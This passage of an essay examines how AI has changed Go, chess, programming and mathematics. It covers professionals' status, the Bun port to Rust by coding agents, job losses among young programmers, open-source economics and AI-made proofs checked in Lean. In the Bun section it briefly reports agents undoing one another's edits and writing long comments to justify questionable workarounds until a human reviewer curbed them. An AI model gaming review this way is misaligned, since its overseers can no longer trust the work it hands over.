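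Cerioli and colleagues attribute the rise to learning from machines, which is a plausible explanation for the years after 2016 but a poor one for 2008, when Go programs still needed a large head start against professionals, who could learn little from them. Human players still make more mistakes as fights accumulate, while engines largely avoid this.

The machines' play also partly supported the older players' judgment. AlphaZero, a later DeepMind program, learned chess without studying any human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* shows that it began by trying all the first moves about equally and ended up preferring many of the ones that people had favoured. Beheim found something similar in Go, where players kept using the main families of openings after AlphaGo.

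### What Lee Sedol lost

In 2024 Lee said that he had stopped enjoying Go. The Asia Business Daily's *Lee Sedol* reports his complaint that people used to be in awe of creativity and originality, and that much of this had disappeared since AI arrived. He has also asked what a professional is for in a game with "a predetermined answer", as translated in Blue Roof Politics' *Lee Se-dol, Go Champion, Looks Back on Defeating AI*.

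Go has always had a mathematical solution, because its board is finite and its rules are fixed. Lantz points out that no one has found it, and that finding it may be beyond any computer that could physically exist. Even KataGo does not play perfectly. But Lee was right that professionals' position had changed. They had been the people who understood Go best, and now any amateur could look up a better move than the champion's. Professionals lost standing as a result, and for Lee the game also lost meaning.

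Most players had never been champions. A club player already knew that thousands of people could beat her, so it made little difference that a machine could too. MacIntyre himself used chess as an example of an activity with internal goods, and players can still work out combinations for themselves even though engines exist.

Other champions have taken defeat more calmly than Lee. The Decoder's *Former Go champion Lee Sedol still seems to be struggling with AI* reports that Magnus Carlsen, the strongest chess player of his generation, called AlphaZero his hero. Carlsen was six when Deep Blue beat Kasparov and grew up with engines, while Lee had been a professional for about twenty years before a program beat him.

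Lee, now a professor at a science university in Ulsan (Nam, 2026, *Marking 10th anniv. of legendary AI-human Go match*), has since softened a little. In March 2026 he said that AI teaching could make Go easier to take up, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Can't stop AI in Go*, though he was speaking at an AI company's promotional event.

### Players, viewers and incomes

Chess has become much more popular since 1997. Chess.com, the largest website for playing it, passed 100 million registered members at the end of 2022 and 200 million in 2025. Many of those accounts must be duplicates or abandoned, and the growth owed a lot to the pandemic, online streaming and a popular television series. Still, Deep Blue does not appear to have put people off the game.

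The evidence for Go is less encouraging. Beheim says the international Go community is larger than ever, but he relies on records of high-level games. His database has about 3,700 games a year from 2016 to the middle of 2024. More than half of all its games date from after 2007, which means it already had at least 3,450 a year from 2008 to 2015. The amount of top-level tournament play therefore seems to have changed little after AlphaGo, and the database doesn't cover local clubs.

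The number of Go players in Japan fell before AlphaGo, from more than 10 million in the early 1980s to only a few million by 2015, according to a long-running leisure survey. In South Korea, Myongji University stopped admitting students to its department of Go studies in 2025, citing money and declining interest in the game. Children there have many more kinds of entertainment than when Lee was young, so AI is probably not the main cause of the decline, but it has not revived interest either. In China, professionals' games against an engine called FineArt are popular online, although FineArt wins about 90 per cent of them even after giving its opponents a head start.

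The best players have kept their incomes. Shin Jinseo earned about 1.48 billion won ($1.1 million) in prizes in 2023. Lee earned 1.41 billion won in 2014, his best year, which was worth somewhat more than Shin's total after inflation. The 2025 Esports World Cup in Saudi Arabia offered $1.5 million in chess prizes. These figures don't cover ordinary professionals, who earn much of their living by teaching and now compete with free software for part of that work.

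### Why people pay to watch weaker players

Kasparov has said that AI has not hurt chess and that people are still interested in human players. This is because the result of a game has no use outside the game, so a better-played game between two computers doesn't replace one between two people. By contrast, a merchant could sell power-loom cloth to a handloom weaver's customers, because they wanted something to wear. A theorem, unlike a chess game, often has uses elsewhere, which is one reason mathematicians disagree about whether chess is a good precedent for them.

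Wiener's limit on a labourer's wage is the cost of doing the same job by steam shovel. That limit applies to people who sold good moves, such as the assistants who used to analyse openings by hand, but not to champions, who sell contests. Engines may help to sell those contests. Many broadcasts show an engine's running estimate of who is winning, so viewers who couldn't judge the position themselves can see that a famous player has just made a terrible mistake.

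People will also watch a human play a machine if the terms leave some doubt about the result. In July 2026 Shin Jinseo played three games against KataGo in Seoul, starting each with two stones on the board, a lead of about 18 points. He had five hours a game, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move and could not calculate during his turns, according to *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) in the Guangzhou newspaper 羊城晚报. Shin lost the first game badly after getting drawn into a fight. In the second he filled a corner with a long, complicated sequence whose correct moves he had memorised from KataGo, leaving less space for the engine to catch up, and won by 4½ points. He won the third by 11½.

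Morse called the last result "absolutely absurd", though he suspected the organisers had turned down some of the settings that make KataGo aggressive in handicap games. The Shanghai news site 观察者网, citing the Korean agency Yonhap, reported that Shin received 250 million won (about $170,000) and a Genesis G90 car.

According to Morse, a couple of rich Korean businessmen who were fans of Shin and of AI put up the money. Professional Go has long depended on such patrons, and in Japan newspapers pay for most of the major titles. Power looms gave owners a reason to stop paying weavers, but a machine that plays Go gives these sponsors no similar reason to stop paying players. Sponsors may still lose interest, and newspapers may run out of money as they lose readers. For now, the Korean sponsors plan to hold the match every year and make KataGo a little stronger each time.

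## Programming, from the software factory to coding agents

Employers pay programmers for software that works and rarely care who wrote it, so managers have been looking for cheaper ways to produce software since the 1960s. They first tried to organise programmers like factory workers, and largely failed. They now have coding agents, which are AI systems that write, run and correct software with little step-by-step direction.

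### The software factory

In October 1968 about fifty computer experts met at a NATO conference in Garmisch, Germany, to discuss why large programs kept arriving late, over budget and full of mistakes. In *Does AI Make Programming Feel Like Factory Work?*, Haldar traces the ambition to run programming like a factory to this meeting. Doug McIlroy of Bell Labs complained there that "the software industry is not industrialized". A manufacturer could order parts from a catalogue, but a programmer who needed a routine to calculate sines usually wrote a new one. McIlroy wanted companies to sell such routines ready-made, in versions that differed in size, speed and precision.

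The same year, Robert Bemer of General Electric proposed a "software factory", where programmers would share one set of tools and managers could measure what they produced. Hitachi opened one in Japan in 1969. In the mid-1970s the System Development Corporation, a Californian defence contractor, set one up with about 200 programmers. Staff at the customers' offices wrote specifications and sent them to the factory for programming. It closed after about three years because project managers disliked giving up control of their programs and stopped sending it work. The Japanese factories did better. Toshiba's wrote control software for one power station after another and could reuse much of the code.

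The American sociologist Philip Kraft thought that managers were doing to programmers what Braverman had described in other trades. *Programmers and Managers* (1977) described how employers had split the job: systems analysts decided what a program should do, programmers designed it, and coders wrote out the instructions. Kraft expected this division to go further with structured programming, which means building a program from small blocks, each with one way in and one way out. Computer scientists recommended the method because it made programs easier to understand. Kraft called it the software manager's answer to the assembly line because it also let a manager give each block to a different, lower-paid person.

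His predictions were mostly wrong. The United States had a few hundred thousand programmers and analysts in the early 1970s and has well over a million software developers today. Their median pay was about $133,000 in May 2024, compared with $49,500 for all workers, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Every student came to learn structured programming, and it probably made programmers more capable.

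Part of the explanation is that people wanted much more software when it became cheaper. Programming is also hard to divide in the way Kraft expected. A weaver can make the same cloth all year, but nobody needs to write the same program twice, because copying it costs almost nothing, so every new program is at least partly a new design. To let somebody less skilled write it without making any decisions, a planner has to specify everything beforehand in so much detail that the planner has more or less written the program.

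The remaining work is translation, which a machine can do. From the late 1950s, compilers, which turn languages such as Fortran into instructions a computer can run, took over most of the coders' work. Kraft was right that employers wanted part of programming to be cheap, unskilled work, but machines kept taking over that part, much as they had taken over the additions that de Prony gave to his human computers.

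McIlroy's catalogue of parts eventually appeared, mostly because programmers published their work as open-source software, which anyone may use and change for free. A modern program may contain hundreds of these packages.

### Naur on what programmers produce

Peter Naur, a Danish computer scientist, gave another reason to doubt the factory in his 1985 essay "Programming as Theory Building". He argued that the main product of programming is the programmers' understanding of the program, which he called their theory of it. Someone who has the theory can explain how each part of the program relates to the outside world and why it is written the way it is, and can see how best to change it. Naur thought that documentation could never convey all of this. A programmer has to recognise when a new request resembles something the program already does, and Naur did not believe anyone could reduce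 this recognition to rules.

He gave the example of a compiler whose developers handed it to a second group that wanted to extend it. The second group had the code, full documentation and the developers' advice, but they kept proposing additions that failed to use what the design could already do. The developers saw at once how to get the same result more simply. Other programmers later took over the compiler without that advice. After about ten years the original structure was still visible, but their additions had made it useless.

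Naur concluded that a program dies when the team that has its theory breaks up, even if the program still runs. He preferred to have a new team write a new program rather than try to revive the old one from its text. His evidence is a couple of anecdotes, though most programmers who have inherited somebody else's code will find them familiar. If he was right, a company whose agents write all its software may own programs that nobody there understands.

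### What agents do and what is left

In May 2026 Jarred Sumner used agents to translate a large program called Bun from one programming language to another. Bun runs JavaScript code outside a web browser, and people download it more than 22 million times a month. Sumner had written the first version himself in a year, using a language called Zig.

In Zig, the programmer has to release each piece of memory when the program has finished with it. Forgetting to do so gradually uses up the computer's memory, and releasing memory too early or twice may crash the program. Bun had so many of these bugs that Sumner was tired of going to sleep worrying about them. The compiler for another language, Rust, rejects most such mistakes before the program can run. But Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, and Sumner (2026) estimates in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that three engineers who knew the code well would have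 needed about a year to translate it, with no time for other work on Bun. He did it in 11 days with Claude, Anthropic's AI.

Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how each common pattern in the Zig code should look in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a written guide. He read the guide, tried the method on three files and then started on all 1,448. For each file, one agent wrote the Rust version, two others looked for mistakes, and a fourth made the corrections. The reviewing agents saw only the new code, without the first agent's reasoning, and had instructions to assume it was wrong. In one file, they noticed that the new code released memory that another part of the program was still waiting to use. At the peak, 64 agents ran at once and produced about 1,300 lines a minute.

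Two minutes into the full run, agents were undoing one another's changes, so Sumner had Claude ban the commands responsible. Later, some agents wrote suspiciously long comments to justify workarounds. Sumner told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem stopped within hours. When something went wrong, he generally corrected the instructions and let the agents redo the code.

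The agents then worked through Bun's existing tests, which make more than a million checks. In two days the number of test files with failures fell from 972 to 23. Once everything passed, Sumner confirmed that the tests were really running, tried the program himself and accepted the new version. The AI would have cost about $165,000 at list prices. He later found and fixed 19 faults that were not in the old version.

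Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner, so he had a reason to present the project well. But Anthropic's coding agent has run on the new version since June, and the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) found evidence of this in his copy of the agent.

Sumner chose the language, decided to translate everything at once, kept the old design, and judged when the result was good enough to use. Unlike Taylor's machinists, he kept the planning and handed over the execution. This is close to the opposite of deskilling, but it is less reassuring for the engineers who would otherwise have spent a year doing the work he handed over.

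This job also suited agents unusually well, because they had a finished program to copy and a large set of tests to check the copy against. Sumner had built up his understanding of Bun over five years, and he kept its design so that his understanding would still apply. Someone who had never written such a program might have directed the agents much less well. Still, agents somewhat weaken Naur's argument. They can read half a million lines of code and explain what a neglected part seems to be for, so taking over a program after its authors have left is less hopeless than it was in 1985.

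### Lawson and the Amazon engineers

In *We mourn our craft*, the programmer Nolan Lawson complained in February 2026 that his job was shrinking to that of "a glorified TSA agent" (an airport security guard), checking the AI's code for anything dangerous. He wrote that "the worst fact about these tools is that they work", and he expected to miss shaping code like clay, chasing a bug until two in the morning, and putting his name to something he was proud of.

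Lawson did not advise programmers to refuse AI coding tools. He thought a senior programmer who did would soon produce a tenth as much code as younger colleagues for twice the pay. In his account, programmers keep using tools that take much of the meaning out of their work because they need the income for expenses such as a mortgage. Several readers replied that AI did not yet write better code than they did. The port of Bun three months later made that claim harder to defend, at least for work with good tests.

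Lawson's comparison with clay has some support from people who write programs to make art. McCormack and Krol, in *Does AI Herald the End of Creative Coding?*, argue that such an artist rarely starts with a finished idea. She changes some code, sees what it does, and gets her next idea from the result, much as a potter responds to the clay. If she hands the coding to an AI, she loses some of those ideas. The argument applies less well to a job like Sumner's, where the old program already did what the new one had to do.

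Amazon's engineers were more worried about pace. Noam Scheiber interviewed three of them for the New York Times in May 2025, and *At Amazon, coder jobs have begun to resemble warehouse work!* (2025) reproduces his report. They said that managers had pushed them to use AI, raised output goals and become less forgiving about deadlines. One said that his team was about half the size it had been the year before but had to produce roughly as much code. One engineer said that the time to build something for the website had fallen from a few weeks to a few days, partly because the team held fewer meetings to discuss other ideas.

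The engineers had seen a similar change in Amazon's warehouses. Workers used to walk miles a day to find goods on the shelves. Now many stand still while robots bring the shelves to them, and each worker picks hundreds of items an hour instead of dozens. Amazon told the newspaper that it had hired hundreds of thousands of warehouse workers since the robots arrived. The robots had not eliminated the job, but some workers found it more repetitive and physically harder.

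Lawrence Katz, a labour economist at Harvard, explained in the same report why AI might give managers more control over programmers. A complicated project used to take a month or two, and nobody could easily tell how hard the programmer was working in the meantime. If an agent lets her finish in a few days, her manager can check far more often. The engineers' employer used the faster tool to ask for more work when it could have shortened their day, much as weavers at Lowell in 1842 had to mind three looms instead of two.

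Three engineers are a tiny share of Amazon's workforce, and one engineer Scheiber spoke to said AI had sped up her work only modestly. But a group that campaigns about Amazon's effect on the climate told him that it was in regular contact with several hundred employees and that they increasingly talked about the stress of using AI. Amazon replied that it regularly reviewed whether teams had enough people.

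Many programmers also dislike reviewing code, which takes up more of their day when an agent does the writing. Willison wrote that it took him about 15 years to get over his dislike of reading other people's code, which he considers a difficult skill. Programmers who spend their days checking an agent's work may therefore be using a skill they never enjoyed or practised much, which is a different complaint from having no use for skill.

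### Writing code and having it work

In March 2026, the programmer Les Orchard offered an explanation for his colleagues' sharp disagreement about AI coding tools. In a passage that Willison quotes, he divides them into "craft-lovers" and "make-it-go people". Before AI, both groups wrote code by hand in the same editors and released the same products, so nobody could tell them apart. Now programmers can let an agent write the code while they decide what to build, or they can insist on writing it themselves, and their choice shows what they liked about the job.

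Orchard's distinction explains why Lawson grieves and others do not, but it does not make Lawson's loss smaller. A 23-year-old who writes compilers for fun commented on his post that no robot would replace their relationship with compilers. A hobbyist can carry on by hand, as a chess player can carry on playing, but Lawson had supported his family by doing work he loved, and an employer who can get the same software faster has little reason to pay for the slower way.

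People also don't always know in advance which group they belong to. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them. One had expected to feel scared or bored by this point, and said he had thought he enjoyed writing code, but "I actually just enjoy what I get out of writing code". Another, who had been programming for 25 years, called the change the end of an era and said that feeling competent at programming had been a core part of his satisfaction at work. A third missed the calm concentration of tidying up code but would gladly give it up to get so much more done.

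On average, respondents said they used Claude in 59 per cent of their work, up from 28 per cent a year earlier, and estimated that it made them 50 per cent more productive. They also said that 44 per cent of the work they did with Claude was on tasks they would not have enjoyed doing themselves. This may be why many of them were content, since an engineer's job improves when they can hand over the dull tasks and keep the interesting ones. Several did this, and one said that the more excited he was about a task, the less likely he was to use Claude. Amazon's engineers, who had output goals to meet, may have had less freedom to choose which tasks to hand over.

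These people work for Anthropic, which makes Claude, and their replies were not anonymous. The company interviewed the first 53 who responded, who probably had stronger opinions than most, and did not count how many missed writing code. The productivity figure is also their own guess, and the research group METR had found that experienced developers overestimated how much AI sped them up.

The grief does not yet show up in broader surveys. Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions, surveys tens of thousands of developers each year about their work. The share who were happy in their jobs rose from 20 per cent in 2024 to 24 per cent in 2025, though most of them had not used agents for long by the time of the 2025 survey.

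### Learning with an AI assistant

Some of Anthropic's engineers worried that they would lose the skills they needed to check Claude's work. A person who debugs a program by hand reads a lot of code unrelated to the bug and learns how the system works along the way. One senior engineer was not very concerned for himself, because he had already learned "the hard way" and usually knew what the answer should look like. He thought a beginner would have to make a deliberate effort to learn as much.

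In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested this with 52 programmers. None had used Trio, a collection of ready-made code that helps a Python program do several things at once, and all of them had to learn it. Half could ask an AI assistant for help, including for complete solutions. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, one of which was to write a timer that keeps counting while other parts of the program run. They then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

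Anthropic reported that the group with AI averaged 50 per cent on the quiz and the group without it 67 per cent. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors. People without AI had made more errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone, which probably taught them how. The AI group finished only about two minutes sooner on average, a difference small enough to be due to chance, although four people without AI ran out of time on the second task.

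Some participants with AI learned about as much as those without it. Shen and Tamkin identified six ways participants used the assistant, based on screen recordings.

| How participants used the AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then let it write the code | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it find or fix errors | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
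| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked about it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

Shen and Tamkin did not assign people to these methods, so those who asked for explanations may have been more curious or more able to begin with, and the groups are very small. But the table gives some reason to think that a beginner can learn from an AI if she uses it to answer questions as well as to finish the job. Letting the AI write everything was the quickest method but taught people little, and an employer with a deadline has no reason to wait while she asks questions.

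The groups with and without AI both enjoyed the tasks, so a programmer using AI may not notice that she is learning less. The group without AI did think they had learned more, however. Shen and Tamkin expect coding agents to reduce learning further, as agents involve the person even less than the chat assistant they tested.

It is harder to say how much this matters. Harper Reed, a programmer who was chief technology officer of Barack Obama's 2012 campaign, told the New York Times that programmers no longer needed to understand their code deeply to make sure it worked. He compared doing so to measuring every angle in a car factory where machines do the cutting. Programmers have given up knowledge before without much harm. For example, few now manage a computer's memory by hand. But a compiler translates the same code in the same way every time, while an agent may misinterpret a request. Sumner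 caught his agents' bad workarounds because he knew what good code looked like.

### Jobs for beginners

Employers also seem to be hiring fewer young programmers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) examined payroll records for millions of American workers up to June 2026 and ranked occupations by how far AI could do the work. Among people aged 22 to 25, employment in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations fell by about 11 per cent after ChatGPT came out in November 2022, while in the other three-fifths it rose by about 10 per cent. Employment in the exposed occupations therefore fell by about 19 per cent relative to the others, compared with 15 per cent a year earlier. The study found no comparable gap among experienced workers.

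The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard* shows that the number of software developers aged 22 to 25 has fallen by more than 20 per cent since late 2022, while the number in their forties has grown by about as much. Across the occupations exposed to AI, young people fell behind mainly because employers hired fewer of them, and this has hardly affected base pay so far. Programmers who already had jobs have therefore mostly kept them, along with their pay. In handloom weaving, by contrast, newcomers kept joining the trade while the rate for a piece of cloth collapsed.

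The economists are cautious about blaming AI. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, they point out that the gap shrinks when they account for education and that some of it began to open before AI was widely used. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) makes the same point about timing in its title. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) notes that Chandar, one of the three economists, had found no systematic difference between more and less exposed occupations in a national survey. That finding and the gap for young workers may both be right, since a fall among the youngest workers can easily disappear in figures for all workers.

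Technology companies also hired heavily during the pandemic and cut back when interest rates rose. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues still find the gap when they leave out technology companies and computer occupations. This is good evidence about accountants and customer service staff, but it cannot rule out interest rates as a cause for programmers, whom it excludes. However, the gap was still widening in 2026, well after interest rates had peaked. AI probably accounts for some of the fall among young programmers, but nobody knows how much.

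Young workers lost the most ground in occupations that rely on knowledge from textbooks and written procedures, while experienced workers gained in occupations that rely on knowledge from practice. This fits Naur's view of programming quite well, because an agent can draw on manuals, but a senior engineer knows why her company's software is the way it is. She gained that knowledge by starting as a junior, and one of Lawson's readers asked how anyone would become senior if AI did the entry-level work.

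Companies will presumably notice if senior engineers become scarce, but each would prefer that another company do the training, because a rival may hire a beginner it has spent two years teaching. Until recently, beginners' work on simple tasks paid for some of that teaching, as small commissions did for young illustrators. Some large employers are still recruiting beginners. Platformer's *The CEO of AWS on why Amazon is hiring 11,000 interns* reports that Amazon was taking on 11,000 interns and new graduates in 2026, although it had cut about 30,000 corporate jobs since the previous October.

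### Stack Overflow, open source and decomp.dev

Programmers have long taught one another outside their jobs, often on Stack Overflow. Someone would post a question, strangers would answer, and other users would vote for the best reply, which stayed online for anyone with the same problem. New questions fell from around 200,000 a month at the site's height to a few thousand a month by the end of 2025.

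Activity on Stack Overflow had been declining for years before ChatGPT, partly because many beginners found its regulars unfriendly. But the economist Maria del Rio-Chanona and two colleagues found in 2024 that activity fell by about a quarter in the first six months after ChatGPT's release, compared with similar sites in Russia and China, where people had less access to it. Experienced users cut back as much as new ones. A programmer who asks an AI gets a faster and usually more polite answer, so most people benefit each time they ask. But other programmers don't see the answer, and nobody earns a reputation by giving it.

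The same thing is happening inside companies. One Anthropic engineer said 80 to 90 per cent of his questions now went to Claude. About half of those interviewed had noticed no change in how they worked with colleagues. But a senior engineer was sad that junior people came to him less often, though he thought they got better answers and learned faster.

Open-source projects depend on a similar exchange, which Miklós Koren and three other economists modelled in the 2026 paper "Vibe Coding Kills Open Source". Vibe coding means telling an AI in plain language what to build and paying little attention to the code. The AI chooses which free packages to use, so the user never reads their documentation, reports a bug or hears of the people who maintain them. Many maintainers rely on users' attention to bring them a reputation, job offers, or customers for a paid version.

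Suppose 10,000 people use a package each year and one in a hundred buys a £50 add-on, which earns the maintainer £5,000. AI then makes the package so easy to use that the number of users doubles to 20,000, but 14,000 of them use it through an agent and never see the add-on. The other 6,000 bring in £3,000, so the maintainer's income falls by 40% even though the number of users has doubled. In the economists' model, if maintainers earn money only from people who use their work directly, some stop sharing it, and eventually everyone has fewer and worse packages to build on.

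Something like this has happened to Tailwind, a popular package for designing web pages. Its creator, Adam Wathan, said in January 2026 that it was more popular than ever, but that visits to its documentation had fallen about 40 per cent since early 2023 and its revenue close to 80 per cent. He had just dismissed three of his four engineers. Other projects are safer because large companies pay people to maintain them, and AI companies could do the same for the packages their agents use most, as Anthropic already does for Bun.

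People get more than money from these projects. One reader of Lawson's post had once contributed to Pinafore, Lawson's free program for reading social media, by adding a star button for switching between accounts on different servers. Lawson reviewed and corrected the code, and credited the reader when he released it. The reader could now have an AI build a personal version of Pinafore, but pointed out that the two would then never have met. Lawson agreed that something human had been lost.

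The website decomp.dev tracked hobbyists' projects to reconstruct the source code of old video games, which companies rarely publish. In October 2026, 404 Media reported that the site was closing because, according to the people who ran it, AI had broken the community side of the work. The hobbyists had no income from this work to lose. A volunteer takes a piece of the finished game and writes code until the compiler turns it into exactly the same instructions. A whole game used to take a team years. The work is ideal for an agent, which can automatically check whether each attempt matches the original and keep trying until it does.

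Chess players kept their hobby after machines surpassed them, but they can always start another game, whereas a video game needs reconstructing only once. After an agent has done it, a volunteer can still work through the same puzzle for pleasure, but no longer has a result to share with people waiting to study the game or run it on new machines. Those people can now do so much sooner than if they had waited for a volunteer to finish.

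### People who can now build software

Far more people can make software than before. Lovable, whose product builds apps from plain-language descriptions, says its users start more than 100,000 projects a day. McCormack and Krol contrast this with the thousands of hours of practice needed to become a competent programmer, and with development tools so awkward that artists had to invent simpler ones.

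A company's count of projects is weak evidence of how many of them anyone uses. McCormack and Krol expect a lot of poor code, some of it insecure, and fear that coding will lose its value as a skill once everyone can be a "builder". They may be right on both points, but professional standards matter little to a shop owner who wants a program to track her stock and could never afford to hire a programmer.

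Experienced programmers have gained in a similar way when they work outside their specialities. An Anthropic engineer who normally wrote the parts of a system that users never see built an elaborate user interface, and told the surprised designers that Claude had done it. His colleagues estimated that 27 per cent of the work they did with Claude, including small tools and repairs that nobody had found time for, would not have been done otherwise, so it took no work from other programmers.

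These newcomers resemble the amateurs whom Sousa wanted to protect, except that the machine makes it easier for them to take part. Some will become curious about the code and learn to write it, as some participants in Shen and Tamkin's experiment learned from the AI's answers. Most will probably care only that the program works, and the shop owner will ask an agent to fix it when it breaks.

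## How machine-made proofs changed mathematics in 2026

Mathematical proofs suit AI agents because a computer can check the result automatically, much as it could with Bun. At the start of 2026, AI systems could solve some of the smaller problems in mathematical research. By the end of November, they had settled two of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose these problems in 2000 and offers $1 million for each. Until 2026, people had solved only one.

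### Results from February to July

On 5 February, eleven mathematicians published ten questions from their own research as First Proof, a test for AI systems. One of the mathematicians was Martin Hairer, a winner of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics. The group knew the answers but had never put them online, so an AI could not look them up. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, David Bessis quotes an estimate by the mathematician Daniel Litt that the AI systems solved between six and eight of the ten, some with human help. The systems also produced many wrong answers, and OpenAI did not know which of its solutions were correct.

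A second set of ten questions followed, under stricter conditions. Terence Tao, also a Fields medallist, reports in *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) that expert referees passed at least one AI solution for seven of the ten. He puts the computing cost at tens to hundreds of dollars per question. The four systems tested used models that were publicly available by late May.

Also in May, an internal OpenAI model settled a question that, according to Smithsonian Magazine, the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős had posed in 1946. If 100 points form a square grid with an inch between neighbours, exactly 180 pairs of points are an inch apart, and other arrangements have more. Erdős conjectured that as the number of points *n* grows, the largest possible number of such pairs grows only slightly faster than *n*, and more slowly than *n* raised to any fixed power above 1. The model disproved this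 by finding arrangements with more pairs than his limit allows.

In July, an Anthropic model disproved the Jacobian conjecture, which concerned rules that turn one list of numbers into another using only addition and multiplication. The conjecture was that if such a rule stretches space by the same nonzero amount around every point, another rule of the same kind can always undo it. The model found a counterexample short enough to fit in a tweet, so anyone with algebra software could check it in minutes. Howlett (2026), in *Mathematicians confront the AI apocalypse*, writes that a few months earlier such a result would have been enough to win a young mathematician a permanent post.

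### How a computer checks a proof

Most of the year's other results needed far longer arguments. Mathematicians usually write proofs in a mixture of formulas and ordinary language, and leave out steps that other specialists can fill in. Those specialists then check the proof by reading it, which usually takes months for a major result (Yates, 2026, *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*).

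A formal proof states every step in a language that a computer can check. To prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, for example, a mathematician writes the numbers as 2*a* and 2*b* and notes that their sum is 2(*a* + *b*). In a formal proof she must also give the rule of arithmetic that allows the last step, and the computer rejects the proof if she gives the wrong one. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) explains that most mathematicians who write formal proofs use a language called Lean, partly because its library, Mathlib, already contains a large body of checked mathematics to build on.

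To write a formal proof, an AI usually makes an attempt, runs Lean, reads the error messages and tries again, much as Sumner's agents worked through Bun's tests. It may also find an argument in ordinary mathematical language first, then translate it into Lean. Thousands of failed attempts do no harm beyond their cost, because Lean rejects them.

People still have to check what Lean has accepted. The post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), on the London mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog Xena, explains how. The first step is to check that the formal statement matches the theorem. Fermat's Last Theorem, for instance, says that no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is 3 or more. In Lean, zero is a natural number, so a version stated for all natural numbers is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

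A long statement is harder to check. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest theorems in mathematics. The theorem's statement alone depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in a library written by AI. Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked the most intricate definitions.

Next, someone has to run the code and confirm that it proves that exact statement. This can take a powerful computer. The formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that Anthropic produced in September was 13 million lines long, and Buzzard's own computer ran out of memory trying to check it.

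Lean itself could also be wrong. A small program called the kernel checks every step of a proof, and in 2026 people using AI found several bugs in the kernel and in similar checkers. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recommends running a proof through several checkers written by different programmers, since they are unlikely to share a bug. He also wrote a checker with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false theorem, assuming the usual foundations of mathematics.

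### The Navier–Stokes dispute

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as air and water move, and engineers use them to design aircraft. Nobody knew whether the speed of a flow that starts smooth could, under these equations, rise without limit somewhere in a finite time. A real fluid cannot do that, so in such a case the equations would no longer describe it.

On 8 September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that this can happen. In the proof, a smooth force acts on a fluid at rest. A vortex forms, narrows and stretches "like spaghetti", and spins faster and faster, although its total energy stays finite.

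OpenAI assigned groups of agents to different versions of the problem, with some trying to prove that breakdown was possible and others that it was not. Nearly 100 agents first solved an easier problem, about fluids without viscosity, in roughly 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to this one and used its coding software to pass the most useful ideas between groups. The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents running at once and found the proof 88 hours after the effort began. Another model took 17 hours to produce and check a version in Lean. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars".

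Twelve hours before OpenAI's announcement, according to Quanta Magazine, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced that he and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had proved that a fluid without viscosity can break down under a smooth force. The proof was a private project, done with the help of several AI models, including OpenAI's, and the two were working towards the full Navier–Stokes problem. Buckmaster credited the basic idea to two other mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa.

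OpenAI says it began work on 1 September, after hearing a rumour that somebody had solved two Millennium problems, and later realised the rumour was about Buckmaster and Alpöge. Buckmaster said that the company at first described its proof as needing very little human input, and that he learned only during a call that a whole team had worked on it. He also asked whether OpenAI had trained its model on the sessions in which he and Alpöge typed their drafts, and said he got no answer. He said he did not know whether it had used their data and was not accusing anyone.

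Scientific American reports that OpenAI denied all the allegations. The company says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before publication, and that it had offered to announce the results jointly and recognise the pair's priority. It thinks anonymised data from the pair's use of its products is unlikely to have helped improve its models, but cannot rule this out. It also points out that the two proofs differ, and it does not intend to claim the prize.

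Outsiders cannot determine what the model learned from. But by OpenAI's own account, a rumour was enough to start the effort, and the proof followed within five days. A rumour used to be much less useful to a rival, who might need years to catch up.

### The October papers

On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 papers presenting AI-generated results in mathematics or theoretical computer science. The best-known paper proves the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. The conjecture concerns how well a computer can approximate the answer to a hard problem.

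Suppose a teacher wants to split a large year group between two halls so that the most pairs of quarrelling pupils are separated. Nobody knows a fast way to find the best split. A method from the 1990s guarantees separating about 88 per cent as many pairs as the best split. The conjecture implies that no fast method can guarantee more, unless a huge class of problems that computer scientists believe to be hard is easy. It has similar consequences for many other problems, so researchers can stop looking for better guarantees.

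OpenAI later retracted three of the papers, none of which had a formal proof, because of a sign error. About 290 of the others came with Lean code, but according to Xena, the code for around 38 of them did not state the paper's main theorem. For example, one paper proves a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its code covers only a lesser result. OpenAI had never claimed that the code covered the main theorem in these cases, but a reader who saw "with Lean code" beside a title could easily have assumed that a computer had checked the whole paper.

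### The Riemann hypothesis

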